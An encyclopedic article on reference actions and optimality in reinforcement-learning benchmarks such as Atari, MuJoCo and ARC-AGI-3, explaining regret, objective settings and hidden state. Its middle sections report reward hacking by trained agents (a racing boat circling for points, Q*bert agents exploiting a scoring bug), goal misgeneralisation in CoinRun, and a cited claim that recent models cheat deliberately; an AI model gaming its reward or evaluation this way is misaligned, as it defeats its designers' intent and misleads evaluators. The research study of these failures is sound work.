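# Correct reference actions in continuous-control and game-playing benchmarks, and their use in diagnosing failures

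## What a reference action is and why benchmarks are asked for one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At every step, the agent gets an observation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Training changes the policy to increase the return. Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of environments with an agreed way of scoring. The score is nearly always some average of the return.

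A reference action is an action, or a set of actions, against which one can judge a policy's choice in a given situation. A chess problem with a mate in two has one, and so does every cell of a maze, since anyone with a map can work out the shortest way to the exit. An Atari game provides a score but no reference actions. Someone who watches an agent lose a life in the submarine game Seaquest can see that something went wrong, but has nowhere to look up what the agent should have done two seconds earlier.

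### Values, optimal actions and regret

The usual formal frame is the Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, sets it out as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything about the past that bears on the future. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count at all, and it may be infinite. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is then its expected discounted return:

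$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

In many tasks the agent never receives the state. A partially observable Markov decision process models this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each, given the state and the action. An agent that sees the full state can act optimally using only the current state, but one that sees only observations generally needs more than the latest one. To act optimally, it has to use its history or keep a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

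Write $V^*(s)$ for the optimal value, the best expected return from $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the optimal action value, the best expected return from $s$ when the next action is $a$. The two depend on each other:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Substituting the left-hand equation into the right-hand one gives the Bellman optimality equation. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent form from control engineering, with costs and a minimum instead of rewards and a maximum.

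The optimal action set in $s$ contains every action with $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s)$. The action regret of $a$ is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the return lost by taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. The optimality gap of a policy $\pi$ is $V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0)$, how far the policy's return from $s_0$ falls short of the best achievable.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Turning left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Turning right and going straight on give no immediate reward, but each leads to a room from which the best expected return is 2. Then $Q^*$ is 1 for left and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the other two, so $V^*$ is 1.8 and the regret of turning left is 0.8. The optimal action set contains both right and straight on, so an answer key that lists only "right" would wrongly count going straight on as an error.

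Regret and gap fit together exactly. The optimality gap is the expected discounted sum of the regrets of the actions that the policy takes:

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

This follows from replacing each $Q^*$ with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The $V^*$ terms of neighbouring steps then cancel, leaving only $V^*(s_0)$ and the rewards the policy collected. A reference action need not be optimal (a strong chess engine's move can serve as one), but an optimal action set is the strictest reference.

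### What the standard suites present and report

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wrapped an emulator of the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, so that a program could play its games. The agent sees the screen, 160 by 210 pixels at 60 frames a second, and answers with one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. Behind the screen the console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and the emulator can save a complete state and return to it later. Current practice, as Castro describes it, is to repeat each action for four frames and to hand the agent the last four processed images together. Papers report the average undiscounted total per episode, although most agents train on a discounted one. Since a point in one game is worth nothing like a point in another, they then convert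 the totals to a human-normalised score, for which *ANO* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Zero is the score of random play and 1, or 100%, that of a fixed human reference.

The continuous-control tasks involve controlling simulated bodies, most of them in the MuJoCo physics engine. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the agent reads 11 numbers and sets 3; in HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner, it reads 17 and sets 6. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the reward in such tasks as forward velocity plus a bonus for staying alive, minus a penalty for control effort. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced a second family of tasks and noted that physical tasks, unlike board games, are continuous in state, time and action. Its tasks range from 3 state dimensions and 1 action dimension to 223 and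 38, according to *V-Simba* (2026), which still treats the suite as a standard benchmark. With one exception, the tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns lie between 0 and 1,000. The MuJoCo tasks have no common scale. Some papers normalise their scores with the formula used for Atari, but take the "expert" score from another learning algorithm. *ANO*, for example, uses TD3, from 2018.

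In board games such as chess and Go, an agent chooses from a finite list of legal moves in each position and receives a reward only at the end, for a win, a draw or a loss. Card games such as poker add cards that the other players cannot see, and they pay out in chips. An agent's results depend on its opponent, so its performance is reported as a win rate, a rating or average winnings per hand against other players, or sometimes as the result of a match against a champion. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, cite AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol at Go as the model for such comparisons.

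### What a total score leaves out

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for Pong of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human. A game ends at 21 points, so an agent that never concedes a point scores 21, which gives the highest possible human-normalised score of 41.7/35.3, or about 118%. In Seaquest, where the references are 68.4 and 42,054.7, the same 118% is a score of roughly 49,700, and the percentage doesn't show how much higher an agent could go, which may be a great deal. Toromanoff and colleagues applied the same formula to human world records and got a median of 4,400% across 58 games, against 200% for Rainbow, the leading agent they tested. (The reference player is a "professional" in the Pong paper and a "beginner" in theirs.) Agents later passed the human reference on all 57 games of the usual set, but *A Review for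 Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still called the word "superhuman" misleading, for the same reason.

No return in the DeepMind suite can exceed 1,000, but 1,000 is usually out of reach. *dm_control* (2020), which documents the suite, says with confidence only that scores below 800 are sub-optimal, so a return of 850 may or may not be the best that any policy could get. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) scores agents against a known optimum. Its score has the same form as the human-normalised one, with a fixed default policy at 0, but 1 represents the optimum that a solver computed beforehand instead of human performance. A score of 0.6 means that the agent achieved 60% of the available improvement over the default policy.

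Without such a reference point, one method will still come first in a comparison even if all of them are poor. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism of the standard suites in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, and add that the ranking itself may be an artefact of reward scaling, random seeds or the choice of environments. Bellemare and colleagues had met the problem at the start, when they tried rescaling scores so that the best of their five learning agents got 1.0 on each game. In Venture, one agent got 1.0 although none of the five came close to a human player. In Tennis and Double Dunk, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. Rankings have the same problem. In *AtariBench* (2026), a test of models that take in both images and text, reinforcement-learning agents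 that specialise in a single game came first on 14 of 16 games, but how close they were to the best possible play is unknown.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), like many Atari papers, reports an "optimality gap", which summarises how far human-normalised scores fall short of a target, usually the human level. The name can be confusing because the calculation does not involve an optimal policy.

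A total return also doesn't show where the mistakes were. Leaving discounting aside, an optimality gap of 10 may come from one blunder that lowered the return by 10 or from a hundred slips that lowered it by 0.1 each. Even a very good return implies little about how the actions were chosen. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) shows this with deliberately crude policies. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One expert episode had a return of −106.45, and replaying its actions blindly in 100 new episodes gave an average return of −104.87, better than the −110 at which the task counts as solved. In Hopper, a policy that looked up the most similar state in an expert's recordings and copied the action got 3,530, against the expert's 3,536. The copied actions do seem nearly as good as the expert's by the benchmark's own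 measure, but a reader who saw only the return could not tell that the MountainCar policy was a fixed list of actions that ignored the car's state.

### The complaint

Gavenski and Rodrigues turn these observations into a general complaint. Their own benchmark, Labyrinth, consists of mazes in which a program can compute the optimal action for every position, and they hold it up against the MuJoCo and Atari tasks. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

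1. To call a single decision right or wrong, one needs a reference action for the situation in which the agent took it.
2. In most states of the MuJoCo and Atari tasks nobody can supply one, because of continuous dynamics, implicit goals or hidden internal state.
3. Debugging a policy, interpreting it and scoring it in fine detail all depend on judging single decisions.
4. So these benchmarks serve all of those purposes badly.

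The argument depends mostly on step 2. With continuous dynamics, the difficulty is the size of the problem. A chess program can list the legal moves, but an action in HalfCheetah is six real numbers. Dividing each of the 17 observed quantities into only ten levels gives $10^{17}$ cells, and each cell needs a value that depends on the values of other cells. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise note that the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation, is computationally intractable outside the lowest dimensions.

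Goals can be "implicit" in more than one way. Gavenski and Rodrigues note that the numbers an agent receives in these tasks omit facts such as the goal's position, because designers assume that training and testing conditions are identical. The reward also may not express the goal. Hopper's reward gives fixed weights to speed, survival and effort, and someone who thinks the point of hopping is to stay upright might call a different movement correct. In games, Bellemare and colleagues observe, people often play without trying to maximise the score. The optimal policy also depends on the discount factor, and Castro considers it unclear which of two policies is better when each is optimal for its own discount.

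The complaint about hidden state applies mainly to Atari, where researchers may not have access to the game's full internal state. Bellemare and colleagues found that fully predicting the player's paddle in Pong requires knowing the last 18 actions, so two identical screens can have different futures and may require different moves.

The lack of a reference action causes the clearest problems in debugging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that agents in the style of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of the game and searches ahead in it, are hard to debug because the model, the search, the training targets and the store of past experience can each fail in a different way. Any of these faults could produce a low score. In a maze with known optimal actions, a researcher can put the agent in any cell, check whether it picks a correct move, then change one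 wall and check again. Interpretation also suffers without a reference action, because an explanation of why an agent chose an action is hard to assess when nobody knows whether the action was a mistake.

Control researchers make the same complaint. In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) list three shortcomings of current benchmarks, the first being that they lack measures of optimality. (The other two are that benchmarks don't measure exactly how far a test situation lies from the training data, and don't let researchers vary one source of difficulty at a time.) Without an optimal policy for comparison, they argue, researchers compare agents with humans or other algorithms, and cannot tell whether an agent has found the global optimum or is stuck at a local optimum of unknown quality. More data would not help. Ibrahim and colleagues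 point out that not one optimality gap can be calculated from Open RL Benchmark, a public archive of more than 25,000 training runs.

All of these groups propose their own benchmarks as the remedy (Pleiss and colleagues generate artificial control tasks together with their optimal policies), so they have some incentive to overstate the flaws of existing ones. Their claims also differ somewhat. Gavenski and Rodrigues write that it is "virtually impossible to define the optimal action" in most states, while Pleiss and colleagues call the optimal policy mathematically intractable, which suggests that it exists but cannot be computed. Implicit goals make a correct action hard to define, while continuous dynamics make one hard to compute. Hidden state may do either, depending on whether the reference action should be based on the simulator's full state or on what the agent could have known.

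## Deciding what the agent is supposed to achieve

An action is optimal only relative to an objective. When the robot stood at its junction, turning left was a mistake because each of the two rooms it could have entered was worth 2. If they had been worth 1, left would have been the only correct action. Choosing reference actions for a benchmark therefore requires first deciding what the agent should maximise, and most benchmarks offer more than one candidate.

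The programmed reward is what the environment's code returns at each step, such as game points in Atari. The designer's intention is what the people who made or adopted the task want the agent to do, such as win a boat race. The training reward is what the learning algorithm receives after researchers alter the programmed reward to make learning easier. In most situations the same action is probably best by all three, but the exceptions are important.

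### How settings change the best action

Atari researchers usually train an agent to maximize discounted, altered rewards but evaluate it on its total game score, which is a different objective. Castro asks papers to state the discount factors used in both training and evaluation; for Atari, the evaluation discount is normally 1. He doesn't object to the mismatch itself, since it can work as a kind of test.

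The usual alteration is reward clipping. Point values differ enormously between games, so the developers of DQN, an influential Atari agent from 2015, limited every reward to between −1 and 1, which let them use the same learning settings for every game. As Castro notes, the agent then cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two routes. The left route gives 1 point immediately and 1 more on the next step, then ends the game. The right route gives nothing for 100 steps, then gives 5 points and ends the game.

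| Objective | Left | Right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game points, no discount | 2 | 5 | right |
| Game points, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 2.00 | 4.52 | right |
| Game points, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 1.99 | 1.83 | left |
| Clipped points, no discount | 2 | 1 | left |

Going left has a regret of 3 points by the measure that papers report. But an agent trained with clipped rewards, or with a discount of 0.99, has learned its task perfectly if it goes left. A grader can correctly mark the move as an error in the game, but the learning algorithm has not failed.

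A time limit can also reverse the choice. With only 60 steps remaining, the right route earns no reward, so the best action depends on the time left, which the screen may not show. The usual limit on Atari is 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing it, to allow fair comparison with human world records, and stopping an episode only after five minutes without any reward. They need the second rule because of faults in the emulator. In *BattleZone*, an episode can get stuck so that even 20 hours of random actions neither score a point nor end the game.

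Many Atari games give the player several lives, and some researchers end a training episode as soon as the agent loses one. Suppose the right route loses a spare life before earning 5 points. In the real game the player still gets the points, but in training the episode ends first. Castro found that this option has a large effect on DQN's scores and that popular software libraries have different defaults. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode at a lost life by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. Two papers can therefore report results on the same game after training agents on different objectives.

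Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms full of traps, shows what agents do with spare lives. In *First return, then explore* (2020), agents learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly, since the game has no penalty for dying. They then often reached the treasure room with no lives remaining, where a bug in the emulated version stops a player on the last life from going on to the next level. The researchers got around the bug by ending episodes at the first death, which turned a useful shortcut into the worst thing the agent could do. They also had to repair the score counter. It rolls over at a million points, and the Atari interface read the drop as a reward of minus one million. By the letter of that programmed reward, an agent just short of a million should have stopped scoring. (Clipping would have reduced the penalty to −1.)

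Two more settings change the game itself and not only the reward. With the usual frame skip of 4, the agent makes only 15 decisions a second, so a reference action calculated frame by frame may require a joystick tap that the agent cannot make. "Sticky" actions add chance to an otherwise deterministic emulator. At each step, with a default probability of 0.25, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A jump that earns 5 points only if it is timed exactly right, and nothing otherwise, is then worth 3.75 on average, so a safe move worth 4 becomes the better choice. The previous action also becomes part of the state, because the emulator may repeat it.

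Castro's experiments show that DQN's scores change greatly with the frame skip, the number of stacked frames and the set of available actions. These settings also make a game easier or harder to learn, so the changes in score aren't quite evidence that the best action changes. But the examples above show that it can, so a list of reference actions for "Atari Seaquest" is incomplete unless it specifies the discount, the time limit and the other settings.

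### High scores that nobody wanted

The programmed reward may encourage something other than the intended behaviour. This is a more awkward problem than the choice of settings, which the researcher controls. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, the player earns points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for making progress around it. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

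In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found two similar cases in Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. They trained their agents with an evolution strategy, a method that makes hundreds of random variations of a neural network, lets each one play, and averages the best 50 to get the starting network for the next round. They did not clip rewards, and they let episodes continue after a lost life so that agents could learn plans spanning several lives.

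One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life, and the agent kept repeating the trick. Another agent finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The previous best for such programs had been around 24,000, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field. The agent could not trigger the bug reliably, and 22 of its 30 evaluation runs ended with a low score.

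It is debatable whether the first of these is a fault. Giving up a life to earn an extra one is within the rules, and a human expert might be proud of it. The blinking platforms are plainly a bug, but under the programmed reward, a player who finishes the first level and moves on to the second in the normal way has probably made an error that loses hundreds of thousands of points. The time limit also matters, because the points seem to keep coming until the episode ends. Without a limit or a discount, the best total would be infinite, and nearly every action would count as optimal as long as the player could still reach the bug afterwards.

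Castro argues that Atari has an advantage because professional designers made its games for people to enjoy, whereas researchers who build their own environments may introduce faulty rewards. The point about bias is reasonable, but designing a game for people offers limited protection against this. Q\*bert and CoastRunners were also made for people, but their scores work well enough only when the player already wants to finish the level or the race. The problem has persisted as systems have improved. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) traces it from the CoastRunners boat to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks by recent models.

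### Training rewards that fit two goals

In the boat race, the reward conflicts with the designers' intention. But even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted, the agent's experience can fit a second goal equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.

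The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from cases like the boat by the score, because the CoinRun agent scores poorly when it does the wrong thing and the boat scores highly.

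A raw success rate hides most of this failure, because it can look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could reflect better avoidance of lava and monsters, and the agent did run straight past coins. A grader looking at single actions would have seen the failure at once, but only if they already knew that the agent was supposed to get the coin.

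Suppose the coin is on a ledge behind the agent. The agent should turn back if the goal is the coin, and keep running if the goal is the end of the level. Every reward it received in training is consistent with both goals. So is the written description in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun and states the goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level". Someone with access to the code can still say that turning back is correct, because the test levels award 10 points for the coin and nothing for the wall.

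In one of the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, even the code doesn't determine the intended goal. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake if the designers wanted it to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things. The training task fits both goals, so there is no reference action until somebody chooses between them.

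An agent's own value estimates are a poor substitute for a stated objective. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Maps of the pixels that influenced the critic also highlighted the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and continued to the right in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the positions the critic valued most. The actor and critic had learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

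More varied training can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made CoinRun agents far more likely to go after it. A separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it relied on the corner unless the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

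The discount also matters in the paper's last example, where an agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest. If the objective is the undiscounted total reward and there is time to spare, the detour loses no reward and the action regret is zero. With a discount, the detour is a mistake because it delays the last reward, though the mistake is small at the paper's discount of 0.999.

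### Games that keep the goal secret

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which working out the goal is part of the task. As the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo function and a click on any cell. The player gets no instructions and, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, has to discover what the actions do, which object it controls and what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so reaction speed doesn't matter. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games contain 183 levels, and the organisers keep another 110 games back for testing.

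Scoring depends on how many actions the player needs on a first encounter, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the organisers rank those who finished it by the number of actions they took and use the middle one as the baseline $h$ (the third fastest, if four or five people finished). An agent that completes the level in $a$ actions gets

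$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

which is the form that *VISTA* (2026) gives for the official scoring program. (The formula printed in the ARC Prize paper applies the cap before squaring, which doesn't fit the maximum of 115% stated in its text.) Twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25%, ten times as many earns 1%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more within a game. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the benchmark total stops at 100%.

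The human count is a good baseline, but it is not an optimum. It comes from a typical successful player, not the fastest one, and it includes the moves that player spent learning how the game worked. The paper discusses a level where people need 20 actions and an agent finds a way to finish in 2. Under the formula above, any solution of 18 actions or fewer would get the same 115%, so the score would not distinguish the 2-action solution from an 18-action one. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions alongside the score. The baseline is also a single number for a whole level, so it cannot be used to identify which of an agent's moves was wasted.

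The developers have something closer to an answer key. To check that levels were not too easy, they ran a program that starts from the opening position, tries every valid action, and builds a graph with states as points and actions as arrows between them. They use the graph to estimate how often random play would win, and reject levels where it succeeds more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for opening levels. For any level the program explores completely, the graph would also give the shortest route to a win from every state, and therefore all the optimal actions for someone who knows the rules. This would work even though the player doesn't know the goal, but not for larger levels, which exceed the limits on time or memory.

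Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly, and they depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to a model and controls what information the model keeps between turns. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private games with no harness was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high under OpenAI's own harness, which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that this newer model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation also recorded 99.9% for Astra with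 a different harness, the Provider Adapter.

A score of 99.9% means the model finished nearly every level and, on the whole, used no more actions than the human baseline. It could still have used many more actions than the shortest solutions require.

### Whether implicit goals rule out reference actions

The programmed reward has to be explicit in the code, or no agent could train on it. The Atari interface reads the score, the MuJoCo tasks calculate the reward from a formula, and every ARC-AGI-3 level contains a test for whether the player has won. Gavenski and Rodrigues's complaint about implicit goals is therefore hard to defend as a claim about the programmed reward. Working out the best action for that reward may take an extreme amount of computation, and in competitive games the best action also depends on the opponent, but these difficulties don't make the goal implicit.

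There is often no agreement that the reward expresses the goal. Benchmark designers can resolve much of this problem by choosing an objective, recording it with its settings, and labelling the reference actions to match. If two objectives are both reasonable, they can produce a set of reference actions for each. Steering into the lagoon would then be labelled correct for the score and wrong for the race, which describes the boat's behaviour better than either label alone.

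The objection is stronger when the intention itself is incomplete. OpenAI says most people understand the aim of CoastRunners as finishing quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. This doesn't specify how many seconds it is worth losing to move up one place. Until someone decides that, some situations in the race have no optimal action, however much computing power is available. OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to complete the course. Demonstrations would provide a reference of sorts, but they would show what people do rather than what is best.

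Many mistakes can be identified without deciding what the agent is supposed to achieve, because some actions are worse under every plausible objective. In Seaquest, several of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. Surfacing for air would have been better for the score, for survival and for any other goal a designer might have had.

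Gavenski and Rodrigues also use "implicit" for facts missing from the agent's observations, such as the goal's location. In such cases, the objective may be clear to anyone who has the code, and the dispute is about what the agent could have known. In ARC-AGI-3, the shortest solution is a fair standard for a player who has learned the rules. A first-time player could match it from the opening move only by luck, and some of the moves that would count as wasted under this standard reveal how the game works.

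## Accounting for state the agent cannot see

In a very small game, we can calculate the exact value of a move that only gathers information. Suppose a reward of 1 is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. An agent can open a door, which ends the episode, or look first, which reduces its reward by 0.1 and reveals the correct door. Someone who can read the simulator's memory would open the correct door at once and earn 1. An agent without that access does best to look and then open the correct door, earning 0.9, which is 0.4 more than it would earn on average by guessing.

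So there are two standards for judging the agent. A full-state oracle is an optimal policy that sees the simulator's complete internal state. A history-based oracle is an optimal policy that uses only the observations, actions and rewards available to the learner. Ouerdane and colleagues split a learner's total shortfall between the two. With $J$ for expected return:

$$\underbrace{J_{\text{full}} - J(\pi)}_{\text{total shortfall}} = \underbrace{J_{\text{history}} - J(\pi)}_{\text{learning gap}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{history}}}_{\text{information penalty}}$$

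The guesser's shortfall of 0.5 consists of a learning gap of 0.4 and an information penalty of 0.1. An agent that looks first earns 0.1 less than the full-state oracle, all of it due to the information penalty. Its learning gap is zero, so more training would not improve its return.

The choice of standard matters even more for single actions. These are the regrets of the possible first moves:

| First move | Regret by full state | Regret by history |
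|---|---|---|
| Look | 0.1 | 0 |
| Open the door with the prize | 0 | 0.4 |
| Open the empty door | 1 | 0.4 |

Full-state labels mark looking as an error in every episode, but they mark an error in only half of the guesser's episodes. Counting errors would therefore rank the guesser above the agent that plays perfectly, which looks before opening a door. Under the history-based standard, opening a door without looking first is an error even when the prize is behind it.

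Full-state labels show which action would have worked, so they are useful for finding the moment when a game became unwinnable. But they are the wrong basis for deciding whether the agent chose badly.

### What an Atari game holds

The agent cannot see most of an Atari game's internal state, but researchers can read the console's 128 bytes of memory at every step and restore saved emulator states.

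The 128 bytes of memory leave out the state of the console's processor registers, timer and graphics chip, as well as the extra memory on some cartridges. *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021) trains a network to predict every bit of the next memory state from the current one and the joystick action, assuming that nothing else matters. This is probably close to true for most games. One can test it by finding two moments with identical memory, playing the same actions from both and comparing what follows. If the results differ, the 128 bytes are missing something relevant. Using a saved emulator state instead avoids the problem.

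An evaluator can find a full-state reference action without understanding the bytes of the saved state. The evaluator restores that state once for each of the 18 joystick actions, tries the action, plays on as well as possible and compares the returns. Playing on as well as possible takes the most computation, but not because some of the state is hidden from the agent.

The evaluator should, however, leave the emulator's random number generator out of the "complete" state. In the last section's example of sticky actions, a safe move worth 4 points was better than a jump that earned 5 only if the emulator executed it, which happens 75% of the time. If the safe move earns 4 either way, an oracle that could read the random number generator would jump exactly when the emulator was about to execute the jump, and would average 4.75. The extra 0.75 comes from knowing the future, which isn't part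 of the current game situation. The Atari interface's ordinary function for copying a state already leaves the generator out.

### Tools that expose the state

A researcher needs to know what the bytes mean to find out what the agent is missing or to set up a particular situation. For *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand, Racah and colleagues read annotated versions of the code for 22 games and labelled 308 variables in memory. Their tool, AtariARI, returns these labels with every frame. Seaquest has 18 labelled variables, including the oxygen meter and the positions of submarines, and Breakout has 35, most of them showing which bricks remain.

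They also used the labels to test what a neural network extracts from the screen. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier to predict each variable from its output. As a best case, they trained one network on the labels. Its average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.94 in Breakout but only 0.52 in Asteroids. A low score may mean that the screen doesn't show the variable, or only that the variable is hard to read from the screen, as with the position of a small moving rock.

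Knowing where a variable is stored may not be enough. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) point out in *OCAtari* that Kangaroo spreads the player's position over several bytes and stores the height as a category. OCAtari converts such codes into a list of objects with positions, sizes and colours. To work out the codes, the researchers had people and programs play the games, located objects on the screen by colour, and looked for bytes that changed along with them. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched how the picture changed.

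OCAtari can build its list of objects from the image, for 46 games, or from memory, for 44, and comparing the two lists shows which objects are missing from a single frame. In Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts blink, so a ghost can be in memory but not on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues deliberately kept such objects in the memory-based list, although this lowers its measured agreement with the image. Some differences don't matter for play. After a death, the picture freezes for a few frames while the list still contains objects that are no longer drawn. OCAtari also lets researchers write to memory, for example to move a ghost and see how the agent responds.

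Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, rewrote several games from scratch so that a researcher can export the state at any moment, change it and restart from there. They tested two agents on their version of Breakout, in which clearing both levels earns 864 points. The agent trained for 10 million steps averaged 407 points, and the one trained for 50 million averaged 777. Earlier researchers had suggested that such agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball along the top. Foley and colleagues set up boards with a tunnel complete except for one brick, and moved the tunnel around. Whatever the board looked like, the less trained agent still favoured the right side and the other the centre column.

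In another test, the ball started at different angles. The agents coped well with most of them but scored nothing when the ball started horizontally. Breakout has no gravity, so a horizontal ball bounces between the side walls forever. Every action is then optimal, so the zero score is not an error by the agents.

Toybox's picture is nearly indistinguishable from the original Atari picture, but its developers consider it almost impossible to reproduce the original physics bug for bug. An action that is correct in Toybox Breakout is therefore only a good guess for Atari Breakout until someone checks it in the emulator.

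### Missing information and missing memory

An Atari agent usually receives four images at a time, covering only about the last fifth of a second. These show which way a ball is moving, but not an enemy that left the screen two seconds ago or the 18 past actions that can affect the paddle in Pong.

The history-based oracle has no such limit. Ouerdane and colleagues define the history as every observation, action and cost so far. Costs are included because a reward can reveal information that the observations don't. Without sticky actions, the Atari emulator is deterministic, so if every episode begins in the same state, the list of past actions determines the present state exactly. An oracle with access to the game's program and its own past actions can therefore compute that state, and the information penalty is zero.

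Randomness that researchers add can make the penalty positive. Some begin each episode with a random number of idle steps, usually at most 30, so at first the game could be in any of about 30 states. With sticky actions, the agent can't be sure which actions the emulator carried out. But the screen often shows this soon afterwards, so the penalty is probably small in most games.

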